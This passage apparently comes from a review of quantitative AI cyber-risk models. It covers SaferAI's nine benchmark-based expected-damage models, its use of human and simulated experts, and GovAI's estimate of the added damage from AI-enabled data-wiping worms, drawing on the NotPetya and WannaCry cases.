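A CCE severity score would also be a poor measure of how much danger a new AI model adds. CCE already assumes an attacker with full access, expert knowledge and ample resources, so the scores would change little if a model gave novices those advantages. CCE describes the harm that a capable attacker could do to one organisation. Some AI risk models instead try to estimate the marginal risk from AI, including for attacks on infrastructure.

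## Nine models that turn benchmark scores into expected damage

CCE sets likelihood aside because analysts have too little data to estimate it. The research group SaferAI does estimate likelihood, in risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack that it published in December 2025. Each model uses AI results on two cyber evaluations to calculate expected annual damage in dollars, which is the sum of the possible yearly losses, each weighted by its probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it.

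They object to capability thresholds because nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces a risk that hasn't been measured. Lukošiūtė and Swanda made a similar criticism, and Swanda is a co-author of the cyber report.

SaferAI's plain-language summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, draws a parallel with nuclear power. In 1975 the US regulator published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulator rejected part of it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such events. SaferAI hopes its own rough figures will attract similarly useful criticism. The parallel is imperfect because data on cyberattacks are much scarcer.

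### Six steps and four quantities

The team first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, using a five-level scale of attackers from hobbyists to the best state agencies. It kept combinations that were common in the past, realistic and distinct from one another. It also kept only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often AI increases the risk of cyberattacks in general.

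The second step is to build a risk model for each scenario from four quantities:

**Expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack**

In the third step, the team estimates a baseline value for each quantity, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. In the fourth, it chooses measurable signs of AI capability, in this case benchmark scores. In the fifth, it asks experts how each quantity would change if AI reached a given score. In the last step, it combines the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together, to show how widely the total could vary.

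The increase over the baseline is the marginal risk only under the strong assumptions that every attacker in the scenario uses AI and that no safeguard stops them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda treated adoption as something to estimate, but in these risk models it is an assumption. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

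### Ransomware against small businesses

The most fully documented scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people who use ransomware supplied by a larger gang. Their victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The baseline calculation is:

**10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success = about $102 million a year**

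Each input relies heavily on judgement. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 individuals and groups worldwide rent ransomware in this way, then applied rough percentages, which left about ten that fitted the scenario. They considered anything from one to 40 plausible.

They estimated the number of attempts in three ways. The workload ten people could manage implied 150 a year, past attacks implied 350, and the income a group would need to stay together implied 400. They chose 200, giving most weight to the first approach. The second approach started from evidence that each criminal carries out three or four successful attacks a year, or about 35 for a group of ten, but the finished model has each group succeeding only about 13 times a year. If the historical evidence is representative, the model's baseline without AI is much too low.

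The damage from a successful attack is about $650,000 in recovery costs, including downtime and lost business, plus $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure is an average across all victims, assuming 30% pay about $550,000 each. A measure of what criminals could steal would leave out the recovery costs, which are about four-fifths of the damage.

The team checked the ransom figure against recorded payments. If everyone in the trade earned as much per person as these groups, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million recorded for 2024. The baseline for ransoms is therefore probably about right. The check does not cover recovery costs, which matter more to the total.

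### From a benchmark score to an estimate

Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 benchmarks and rejected most, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model for grading. They kept Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. In the small-business ransomware model, the numbers of attackers and attempts depend on BountyBench scores, the damage depends on Cybench scores, and the probability of success depends on both.

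The experts saw a particular task rather than a percentage score, and assumed that AI could solve that task and every easier one. This assumption requires ranking the tasks by difficulty. Cybench has a ranking based on how quickly the fastest human team solved each task. BountyBench has none, so the researchers had an AI model rank its tasks in four ways, merged the four lists, and asked a human specialist to check part of the result.

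Real AI agents do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the team needed a rule for converting their results. The best agent it knew of in October 2025 had found five of the *BountyBench* flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve those 14.

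The agent had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones. Those three might matter far more to an attacker, but the experts estimated the harm from a hypothetical AI model that could do none of them. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. They also note that the agent had three tries at each task, which makes current AI look slightly too strong, and that the public results left out newer models, which makes it look too weak.

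For Cybench, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved about 20 (55%) of the 37 puzzles that Anthropic tested. They counted the untested puzzles as failures and assumed that the model could solve the 20 easiest.

### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

The team invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. They worked only on the small-business ransomware scenario. Each gave 50 estimates, covering ten parts of the risk model at five levels of AI capability, with a range and a written reason for every estimate. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

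Much of the discussion was about obstacles that AI might not remove. Some experts doubted AI would bring in many new groups, because criminals also need a reputation, and one ransomware gang had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from its partners. Others thought AI could allow more attempts by speeding up the slowest technical work, but it was unclear whether groups would want the extra attention.

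The answers show how hard the task was. One expert put a quantity at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of capability. Experts whose views were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but some did not. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged only 0.38.

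Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so the team also used simulated experts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional roles, such as malware analyst and network defender, and asked each for estimates. A human specialist then looked for implausible answers. For the other eight scenarios, all the estimates of how AI changes the risk come from these simulated experts.

The human and simulated experts largely agreed about probabilities on the scenario that both groups assessed. The simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For counts and amounts of money, the simulated experts' estimates were as much as 70% lower. The risk model multiplies these quantities, so the gaps compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

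The two groups were judging different levels of AI. The human experts had fewer tasks to consider, so their "current" AI was a model that could solve the 11th easiest Cybench puzzle, while the simulated experts' could solve the 19th easiest. The humans therefore expected more harm than the simulated experts did, even though their model was weaker on that benchmark.

Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts resemble cautious human ones and that their totals may be too low. They may be right, but nobody knows whether the simulated or human experts are closer to the truth. The simulated experts also made logical errors, sometimes predicting less risk from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though such a model could by definition solve all the easier ones.

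In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the same ransomware questions to panels based on two other AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz had also worked on the SaferAI report. The new panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities, but open-ended counts again produced some of the largest disagreements. One systematic gap came from an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent once the researchers clarified it.

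They also tested simulated experts by hiding one AI agent's benchmark score and asking a panel of them to predict it from the other agents' scores. The same two AI models were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. But the ranges they gave contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If the simulated experts in SaferAI's study were similarly overconfident, the real uncertainty is wider than the published ranges. The test also covered only benchmark scores, and predicting those is a different task from predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware.

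### Results across the nine scenarios

With the AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminal | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Theft and sale of login details | Higher |
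| Criminal group of about ten | Overloading an online service | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Ransomware, small business | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Ransomware, large business | Lower |
| Highly capable state group | Disruption of a regional power company | Higher |
| Highly capable state group | Disruption of a multi-state power company | Higher |
| Top state agency | Espionage against a defence contractor | Lower |

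The two decreases are doubtful. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but a top state agency could simply stop using a tool that did so. Part of the decrease also comes from the simulated experts' uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even when the most likely value stays the same. The same effect may have made some of the seven increases too small.

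Estimated risk was significantly higher still for an AI model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. In the scenario with the larger power company, for example, the simulated experts thought that AI in 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks, but that a model that could solve every task probably could.

To find out which of the four quantities caused each change, the team compared their proportional increases on a logarithmic scale:

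**Share of a quantity = log(average with AI ÷ average without AI) ÷ sum of the absolute values of all four logs × 100**

If AI doubled both the number of attackers and the damage per attack and changed nothing else, each would account for 50% of the increase in expected damage. No single quantity was the main cause across all nine scenarios, and one that contributed a great deal in one scenario could have a negligible or even negative effect in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought the risk of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure would limit it.

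The probability of success rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage. The team included ransomware victims of two sizes to see whether AI would help criminals move on to larger firms, and found no clear sign that it would.

The report also gives ranges for small-business ransomware. The table shows the most likely value of each quantity from 100,000 simulation runs using the simulated experts' estimates, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

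| Quantity | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.70 million ($0.28 million to $1.84 million) | $0.76 million ($0.38 million to $1.53 million) |
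| Expected annual damage, including ransoms | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The table's $103 million and 1.6% can't be compared directly with the baseline figures. The baseline figures come from multiplying most likely values together, whereas the table gives the peaks of simulated distributions, which are heavily lopsided. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that AI added almost nothing to the baseline damage of $102 million and made attacks less likely to succeed. When Murray and colleagues compared averages calculated in the same way, both the probability of success and the total damage were higher with AI.

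The most likely total nearly doubles from the first column to the second, but the uncertainty within each column is far larger. In the first column, the upper end of the range is about 200 times the lower end. The range accounts for uncertainty about the inputs, but not for the possibility that multiplying four quantities poorly describes how ransomware works.

### What the dollar figures leave out

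Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can cause psychological and physical harm and even deaths, but for simplicity they use dollars as an "all-encompassing metric". The small-business ransomware model counts only the ransom and the victim's recovery costs. The targets it draws on include healthcare, and an attack on a clinic would count the same as an attack on a shop with the same ransom and recovery costs, even if a patient died. Harm to patients came up at the workshop as a threat that might let attackers demand more money.

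The damage figure also omits losses that spread beyond the direct victim, such as those at Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers. A survey of what victims spent on recovery would not include these losses.

An annual average also doesn't show how bad any single attack could be. The $102 million baseline represents nearly 130 successful attacks costing about $0.8 million each, while California's SB 53 focuses on single catastrophic incidents. Murray and colleagues accept that rare catastrophes could account for much of the expected harm and that experts find them hard to include when estimating an average. They recommend modelling such catastrophes separately.

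The method doesn't require any of this. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues let whoever builds the risk model choose the unit of harm, and SaferAI's summary suggests counting casualties for chemical and biological attacks. A version for hospitals could count deaths or delayed operations, but someone would have to estimate how many of each an attack would cause.

### Two benchmarks and much stronger AI

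Neither benchmark tests persuasion, yet the largest estimated increase was in phishing, which depends on it. The experts had to use an AI model's skill at finding software flaws to guess how well it writes deceptive emails. The report acknowledges that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* calls the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation" and reports that some experts considered a task irrelevant to the estimate they had to make.

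AI progress also seems to have made the estimates for October 2025 out of date. The team chose its benchmarks partly because AI was still far from solving them completely. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of the puzzles it attempted in 2025. Newer models' results on AISI's and Irregular's tests, described earlier, are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the estimates for fully solved benchmarks probably describe current AI better than those for October 2025 do.

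Once AI solves every benchmark task, the risk models can't reflect further progress. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect scores on Cybench and *BountyBench*, the risk models would give them the same expected damage, despite their opposite results on the Zero Energy cyber range. The estimates at that level are also the least certain, because the human experts disagreed more about counts and costs as the tasks became harder.

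The team plans to add other evidence, including results from cyber ranges and records of real incidents. With human experts, each new benchmark would mean weeks or months of further work. Lorenz and Fritz see it as a main advantage of simulated experts that they can be questioned again whenever the evidence changes.

### Whether to break the question down

A commenter named Fabien challenged the whole approach in the discussion of SaferAI's summary. He proposed showing experts an AI model and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year. He argued that multiplying separate estimates misses the reactions that could matter most. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will attempt them. If losses mount, victims will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Defenders could also use the same AI to fix their software first.

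The team replied that specialists find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind. It cited older research that supports breaking such questions into parts, but admitted that the findings might not apply here. Fabien was unconvinced, and wrote that if experts agree on the parts but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a structure chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

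The team acknowledged that its risk models treat the quantities as independent, and it called the models' static nature "probably the biggest drawback for now". It left out defenders' reactions because it thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster. The record pace of software patching in 2026 casts some doubt on that assumption.

Estimating each quantity separately lets outsiders find the weak estimates. Anyone who doubts that a ransomware group makes 200 attempts a year can see where the number came from and try another. A single expert guess of $100 million would give them no component estimates to check. The team also hopes to use direct estimates of total damage to find where its breakdown is unrealistic.

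For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but they consider the results useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. Even these comparisons require some caution, because human experts assessed only one scenario, and the simulated experts' estimate of the increase in that scenario was far lower than theirs. If the size of that error varies between scenarios, the order of the scenarios could change too.

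The companion paper suggests using real-world data to correct the estimates. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures show no effect, the modelers should review it. For ransomware, that would require reliable counts of attacks and their costs, but many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and failed attacks often leave no public record.

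## A model of the damage from AI-assisted computer worms

SaferAI's researchers estimated damage from nine kinds of attack at several levels of AI skill. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated how much damage would follow from one kind of attack, data-damaging worms, if AI reached one particular level of skill. These worms are malicious software that spreads between computers by itself and wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on large numbers of them. Halstead and Righetti conclude that AI at that level would plausibly add billions of dollars a year to the expected damage.

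Most of the evidence behind the model comes from two worms released in 2017. North Korea released WannaCry, apparently to raise money, and it disrupted English hospitals and many other victims. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread and disrupted firms around the world, as Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) describes.

### One threshold

Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers launched worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of computers. Software makers then made their products more secure. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of major worm attacks has only two entries since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya. Both used stolen US National Security Agency hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had published online in April 2017.

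Halstead and Righetti infer that very few attackers can make "elite exploits", meaning unusually powerful ways of breaking into widely used software, and that this is the main obstacle to a major worm attack. Their threshold would be met if a study found that access to the best AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

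They then estimate the expected damage twice, first assuming that AI improves no further and then assuming that a study has produced this result. The difference between the two estimates is the marginal risk. The second estimate also assumes that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. Righetti's earlier report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), is about turning capability tests into risk assessments for another danger.

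A single threshold makes the survey questions simpler than SaferAI's and gives AI developers something definite to test for. But the result does not cover a model that helps 10% of hackers, or one that helps 60%. Testing for the threshold directly would mean paying many skilled people for three months, and a benchmark score would be only indirect evidence. The estimate is also conditional on AI reaching the threshold, so it does not include the chance of that happening.

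The threshold may also be the wrong one. After the 2017 leak, anyone could download the agency's tools, yet no individual or criminal gang used them for a major worm attack. This is limited evidence, because attackers had only a few months before most computers were patched. Halstead and Righetti accept that the remaining steps might still stop less skilled attackers, but add that an AI model able to make elite exploits would probably be good at those steps too.

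Warnings based on the threshold could also come too late, because some worms might do severe damage without elite exploits. For example, the GovAI model leaves out worms that change after release. Scientific American has since reported that researchers used an isolated virtual environment to build a prototype AI-powered worm that can learn.

### Capability, willingness and damage

The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Capability is the chance that an attacker in a class could launch a data-damaging worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would launch one if able. Damage is the economic loss the worm would cause.

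**Chance of an attack from one class = capability × willingness**

**Chance of at least one attack = 1 − (chance that none of the five classes attacks)**

**Expected annual damage = chance of at least one attack × damage**

If the chance of an attack in a given year is 20% and the attack would cost $10 billion, the expected annual damage is $2 billion. The model counts only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might lead to better security or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti did not think they could model either effect.

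For simplicity, Halstead and Righetti assume that all attackers in a class have the same ability. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold at which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers succeed and the rest fail. Survey respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so a quarter would be thousands of people, any one of whom could release a worm. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate quantity.

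### Why the published damage figures are unreliable

Johansmeyer's list puts the damage from two early worms, SoBig and MyDoom, at $65 billion and $67 billion. Halstead and Righetti think both figures are far too high. The sources give no calculations, and Johansmeyer warns that the figures are poorly sourced. Where sources disagree, he uses the highest figure, because he wants to show that cyber risk is lower than many people argue, even if the high estimates are right.

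Estimates of the damage from a single worm can differ widely. Those given at a 2003 congressional hearing for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One estimate of the damage from the 1999 Melissa worm exceeds $1 billion, but the worm's creator admitted in his plea agreement to causing just over $80 million.

Many of the largest early figures came from a security firm called mi2g, which did not publish its method. Critics argued that high estimates helped it attract attention and customers. Its data imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, whereas a regular survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise in the cost of cybercrime. If mi2g's 1999 figure was right and damage then grew as the survey suggests, the total for 2003 was about $4 billion rather than $120 billion.

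The usual damage estimates for the 2017 worms are also poorly sourced. A widely quoted estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya comes from Tom Bossert, then a White House adviser, and no calculation is public. Estimates of $4 billion and $8 billion for WannaCry both trace to the same insurance company, but Halstead and Righetti could not find the original source for either.

### About $10 billion for NotPetya

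The GovAI report found only one academic study that estimates NotPetya's cost and explains how. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traced losses from infected companies to their customers and suppliers. It identified eight infected firms outside Ukraine that had together reported losses of $1.8 billion, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk. It then compared 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those firms with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and country. An appendix to the GovAI report describes the method.

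Annual profits at customers of NotPetya's victims fell by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their assets, or $7.3 billion on a conservative estimate. The effect on the victims' suppliers was not statistically significant, whereas suppliers lost heavily in the Jaguar Land Rover case. The two cases probably differ because NotPetya's victims stopped delivering things that other firms needed. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, and that cash reserves and bank credit helped firms get through the disruption.

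Together the two losses come to $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. The GovAI report describes the $7.3 billion as lost revenue in its main text but as lost profit in its appendix. Profit is more likely to be correct, since Crosignani and colleagues report "a four-fold amplification of the initial drop in profits".

Halstead and Righetti think the total could still be too high because, as in the Jaguar Land Rover case, rivals may have gained business and some sales were only delayed. If the unaffected companies in the comparison group gained business from the affected ones, the gap between the two groups would be larger than the loss to the economy.

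The total could also be too low, because the study left out government bodies, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, where about 75% of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti calculate that including Ukraine, adjusted for its lower incomes, would raise the total to roughly $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti's own method gives a much lower figure. It starts from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. Dividing that loss by the number of infections in Ukraine, then adjusting for average income in each affected country, gives about $2.6 billion worldwide. But nobody can verify the minister's claim, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the supply-chain study and settle on about $10 billion.

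A total in dollars also understates the harm in Ukraine. One official said about 10% of the country's computers failed on the day of the attack and half of those were beyond repair. But average income there was a tenth to a twentieth of that in other affected countries, so the same disruption cost fewer dollars. Halstead and Righetti point out that losing a given sum does more harm to a poor person than to a rich one, and that most of the harm to welfare may have been in Ukraine.

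### About $1 billion for WannaCry

No systematic estimate of WannaCry's damage exists, so Halstead and Righetti made two rough ones. For the first, they assumed that each of WannaCry's roughly 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which gives about $4 billion. They treat this as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each computer.

The second starts from the £5.9 million that Ghafur and colleagues estimated WannaCry had cost English hospitals. Scaling this up to the whole health service and then to the world gives about $1 billion. The result depends heavily on the scaling method. A footnote in the GovAI report gives an alternative calculation, based on the assumption that the world economy lost the same share of its income as the health service lost of its budget. The result is then between $4.4 billion and $68 billion, depending on which published estimate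 of the health service's costs is used.

Halstead and Righetti consider $1 billion to $4 billion credible but have less confidence in this range than in their NotPetya estimate. When they later calculate the historical risk, they use $1 billion, the bottom of the range.

They suggest that the two worms may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. But the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which the Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated cost £1.9 billion (roughly $2.5 billion), may have cost about as much as WannaCry. The GovAI model also leaves out harm to health. It counts the hospital appointments cancelled because of WannaCry only as a cost to the health service, although Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths.

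### A worst case of about $100 billion

Both worms could have done much more damage. A researcher found a way to stop WannaCry after about seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to hit Ukraine. Many organisations had also installed security updates that protected them. The table shows three rough calculations of what might have happened in 2017 without these limits, and a set of scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019.

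| Assumption | Worldwide loss |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads at the same rate for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The world loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
| The world loses 5% of its computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Lloyd's three scenarios | $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion |

The third calculation appears to contain an error. Replacing 5% of the assumed 2 billion computers worldwide at $500 each would cost $50 billion, not $25 billion. Neither figure includes lost business.

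Halstead and Righetti think the highest figures are implausible. As a worm spreads, it finds fewer new computers to infect, and organisations have time to disconnect their systems. Damage also grows more slowly than the number of infections. If a company has to close once 10% of its computers stop working, infecting the other 90% adds much less to its losses.

The Lloyd's scenarios are more detailed. In the mildest, a worm encrypts about 30 million computers and causes $85 billion in losses: $50 billion from lost productivity and consumption, $26 billion from knock-on losses at other firms, $8 billion from cleanup and $1 billion from extortion. The loss per infected computer is about $2,800, compared with the $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti infer for NotPetya. They take this gap as some evidence that their extrapolations are too high, although they could not follow all of Lloyd's calculations.

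Their worst case of about $100 billion is therefore a judgement based on several weak estimates. Security has improved since 2017, so they think this is near the upper end of the damage a worm could do today. They propose a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a future attack.

The report does not use that range consistently. The section with the model's results gives $1 billion to $150 billion, while a later calculation uses $10 billion to $100 billion. Expected damage rises in proportion to the damage per attack, so lowering the minimum from $10 billion to $1 billion could noticeably reduce the result.

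### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, and 21 took part in the first wave in July and August 2025. Eight were cybersecurity experts and 13 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, included 13 superforecasters but only four experts. Participants read a 16-page summary of the evidence, which left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates to avoid influencing them.

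The first wave asked directly about the damage that worms would do in 2026. The table gives the median answers.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion, if AI meets the threshold | 41% (3.5 times the baseline) | 15% (3 times the baseline) |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, if AI meets the threshold | $67 billion | $33 billion |

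Halstead and Righetti think the baseline damage figures are implausible. Two major attacks between 2009 and 2025 imply about a 13% chance of a major attack each year and expected damage of around $1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what the respondents estimated. Even that rate is uncertain, because both attacks used tools from the same leak and so are closer to one event than two.

Very unlikely catastrophes may explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage that year. That chance alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but using the lower figure here would reduce the expected damage by between $0.9 billion and $9 billion.

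Halstead and Righetti give more weight to their other methods, but their abstract still reports that expected damage rose to "tens of billions of dollars". The abstract warns of high uncertainty but does not mention that they find the baseline implausible.

The three-part model gives a lower result. If AI met the threshold, expected damage from the first major attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The upper end of each 90% confidence interval is 10 to 100 times the lower end.

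Experts and superforecasters broadly agree with the authors on the size of the risk, but the three groups' estimates are not independent. The survey did not ask for the damage figure used in the model, so all three versions of the model use the authors' range. The authors also adjusted some of their capability estimates to match the survey. The agreement between the groups is therefore weaker evidence than if each had worked separately.

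The study has other weaknesses. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. Participants could not discuss their answers with one another. If AI did not meet the threshold by the end of 2025, events in 2026 cannot show whether the conditional forecasts were right.

### Disagreement about who would attack

Respondents in the second wave estimated how likely at least one attacker in each class would be to release a data-damaging worm within a year if able to.

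| Type of attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State such as the US, China or Russia | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The three groups agree about individuals, mainly because there are so many of them. They disagree most about organised teams. Halstead and Righetti argue that criminal gangs avoid attacks that attract too much attention from the police. For that reason, the gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers from 2008, never used it for a major attack. States also have reason to hold back, because a worm can damage companies in their own country, as NotPetya did in Russia. But Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in their figures for gangs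 and states because there are so few past cases.

The respondents also disagreed with each other, and their answers ranged from near zero to more than 60% for every type of attacker. Because there were only four experts, one person's answer could change the expert median substantially.

These disagreements affect the estimate of total risk less than the estimate of which attackers it comes from. The source of the risk matters for policy because a safeguard that stops hobbyists may do little against a state.

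### Disagreement about releasing the model

In the first wave, respondents compared three ways of releasing an AI model that met the threshold. The baseline was to let anyone download it without safeguards. The second was to keep it on the company's servers and train it to refuse dangerous requests. The third was to give four large software companies and three vetted groups of security testers unrestricted access for four months, then let anyone download it.

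The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the second and third options would reduce the risk of a $10 billion attack, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many expected that refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and worried that more capable ones would steal the model. Several doubted that defenders could fix enough in four months, and some argued that the eventual release would cancel out the benefit.

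How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people install fixes. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of common software install them within two weeks to three months. They expect AI to increase the risk most during that gap, but the longer-term effect is unclear because software makers can also use AI to find flaws before releasing a product.

Organisations update industrial systems much more slowly than office computers. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations updated their operational technology at least once a month. Four months might be enough to protect most office computers but leave many factories and water companies exposed.

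### After Claude Mythos

The survey ended before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. According to the main text of the GovAI report, the median expert expected AI to meet the threshold in 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2030, but the report's summary gives 2031 and 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think AI may meet the threshold sooner than either group forecast.

Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had met the threshold when they finished the report, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available. A developer's restrictions could keep the extra damage well below the estimate even if its model were capable enough to meet the threshold. Halstead and Righetti find it "difficult to rule out" that an unrestricted, downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet the threshold.

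The evidence on its skill is suggestive but incomplete. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* quotes Anthropic's account of engineers "with no formal security training" who asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. That is close to the situation the threshold describes, but it is an anecdote and doesn't show how many people who tried this succeeded. Halstead and Righetti found that none of the exploits Anthropic had described met every part of their definition of an elite exploit.

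Security practitioners quoted by CyberScoop were less cautious. They wrote that capabilities that once required a state's resources "are now becoming broadly accessible". OpenAI has since given two Astra models its Critical rating, which covers a similar skill, but released them with safeguards.

Restrictions on the strongest models seem to have limited their misuse so far. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases involved Mythos or a similarly capable model. But Anthropic can report only the misuse of its own models that it detects.

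The restrictions may not help for long. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that freely downloadable models are about six months behind the best ones. They therefore suggest that developers setting capability thresholds should consider the damage a model could add in its first six to 12 months. After that, attackers could probably use a downloadable model instead.
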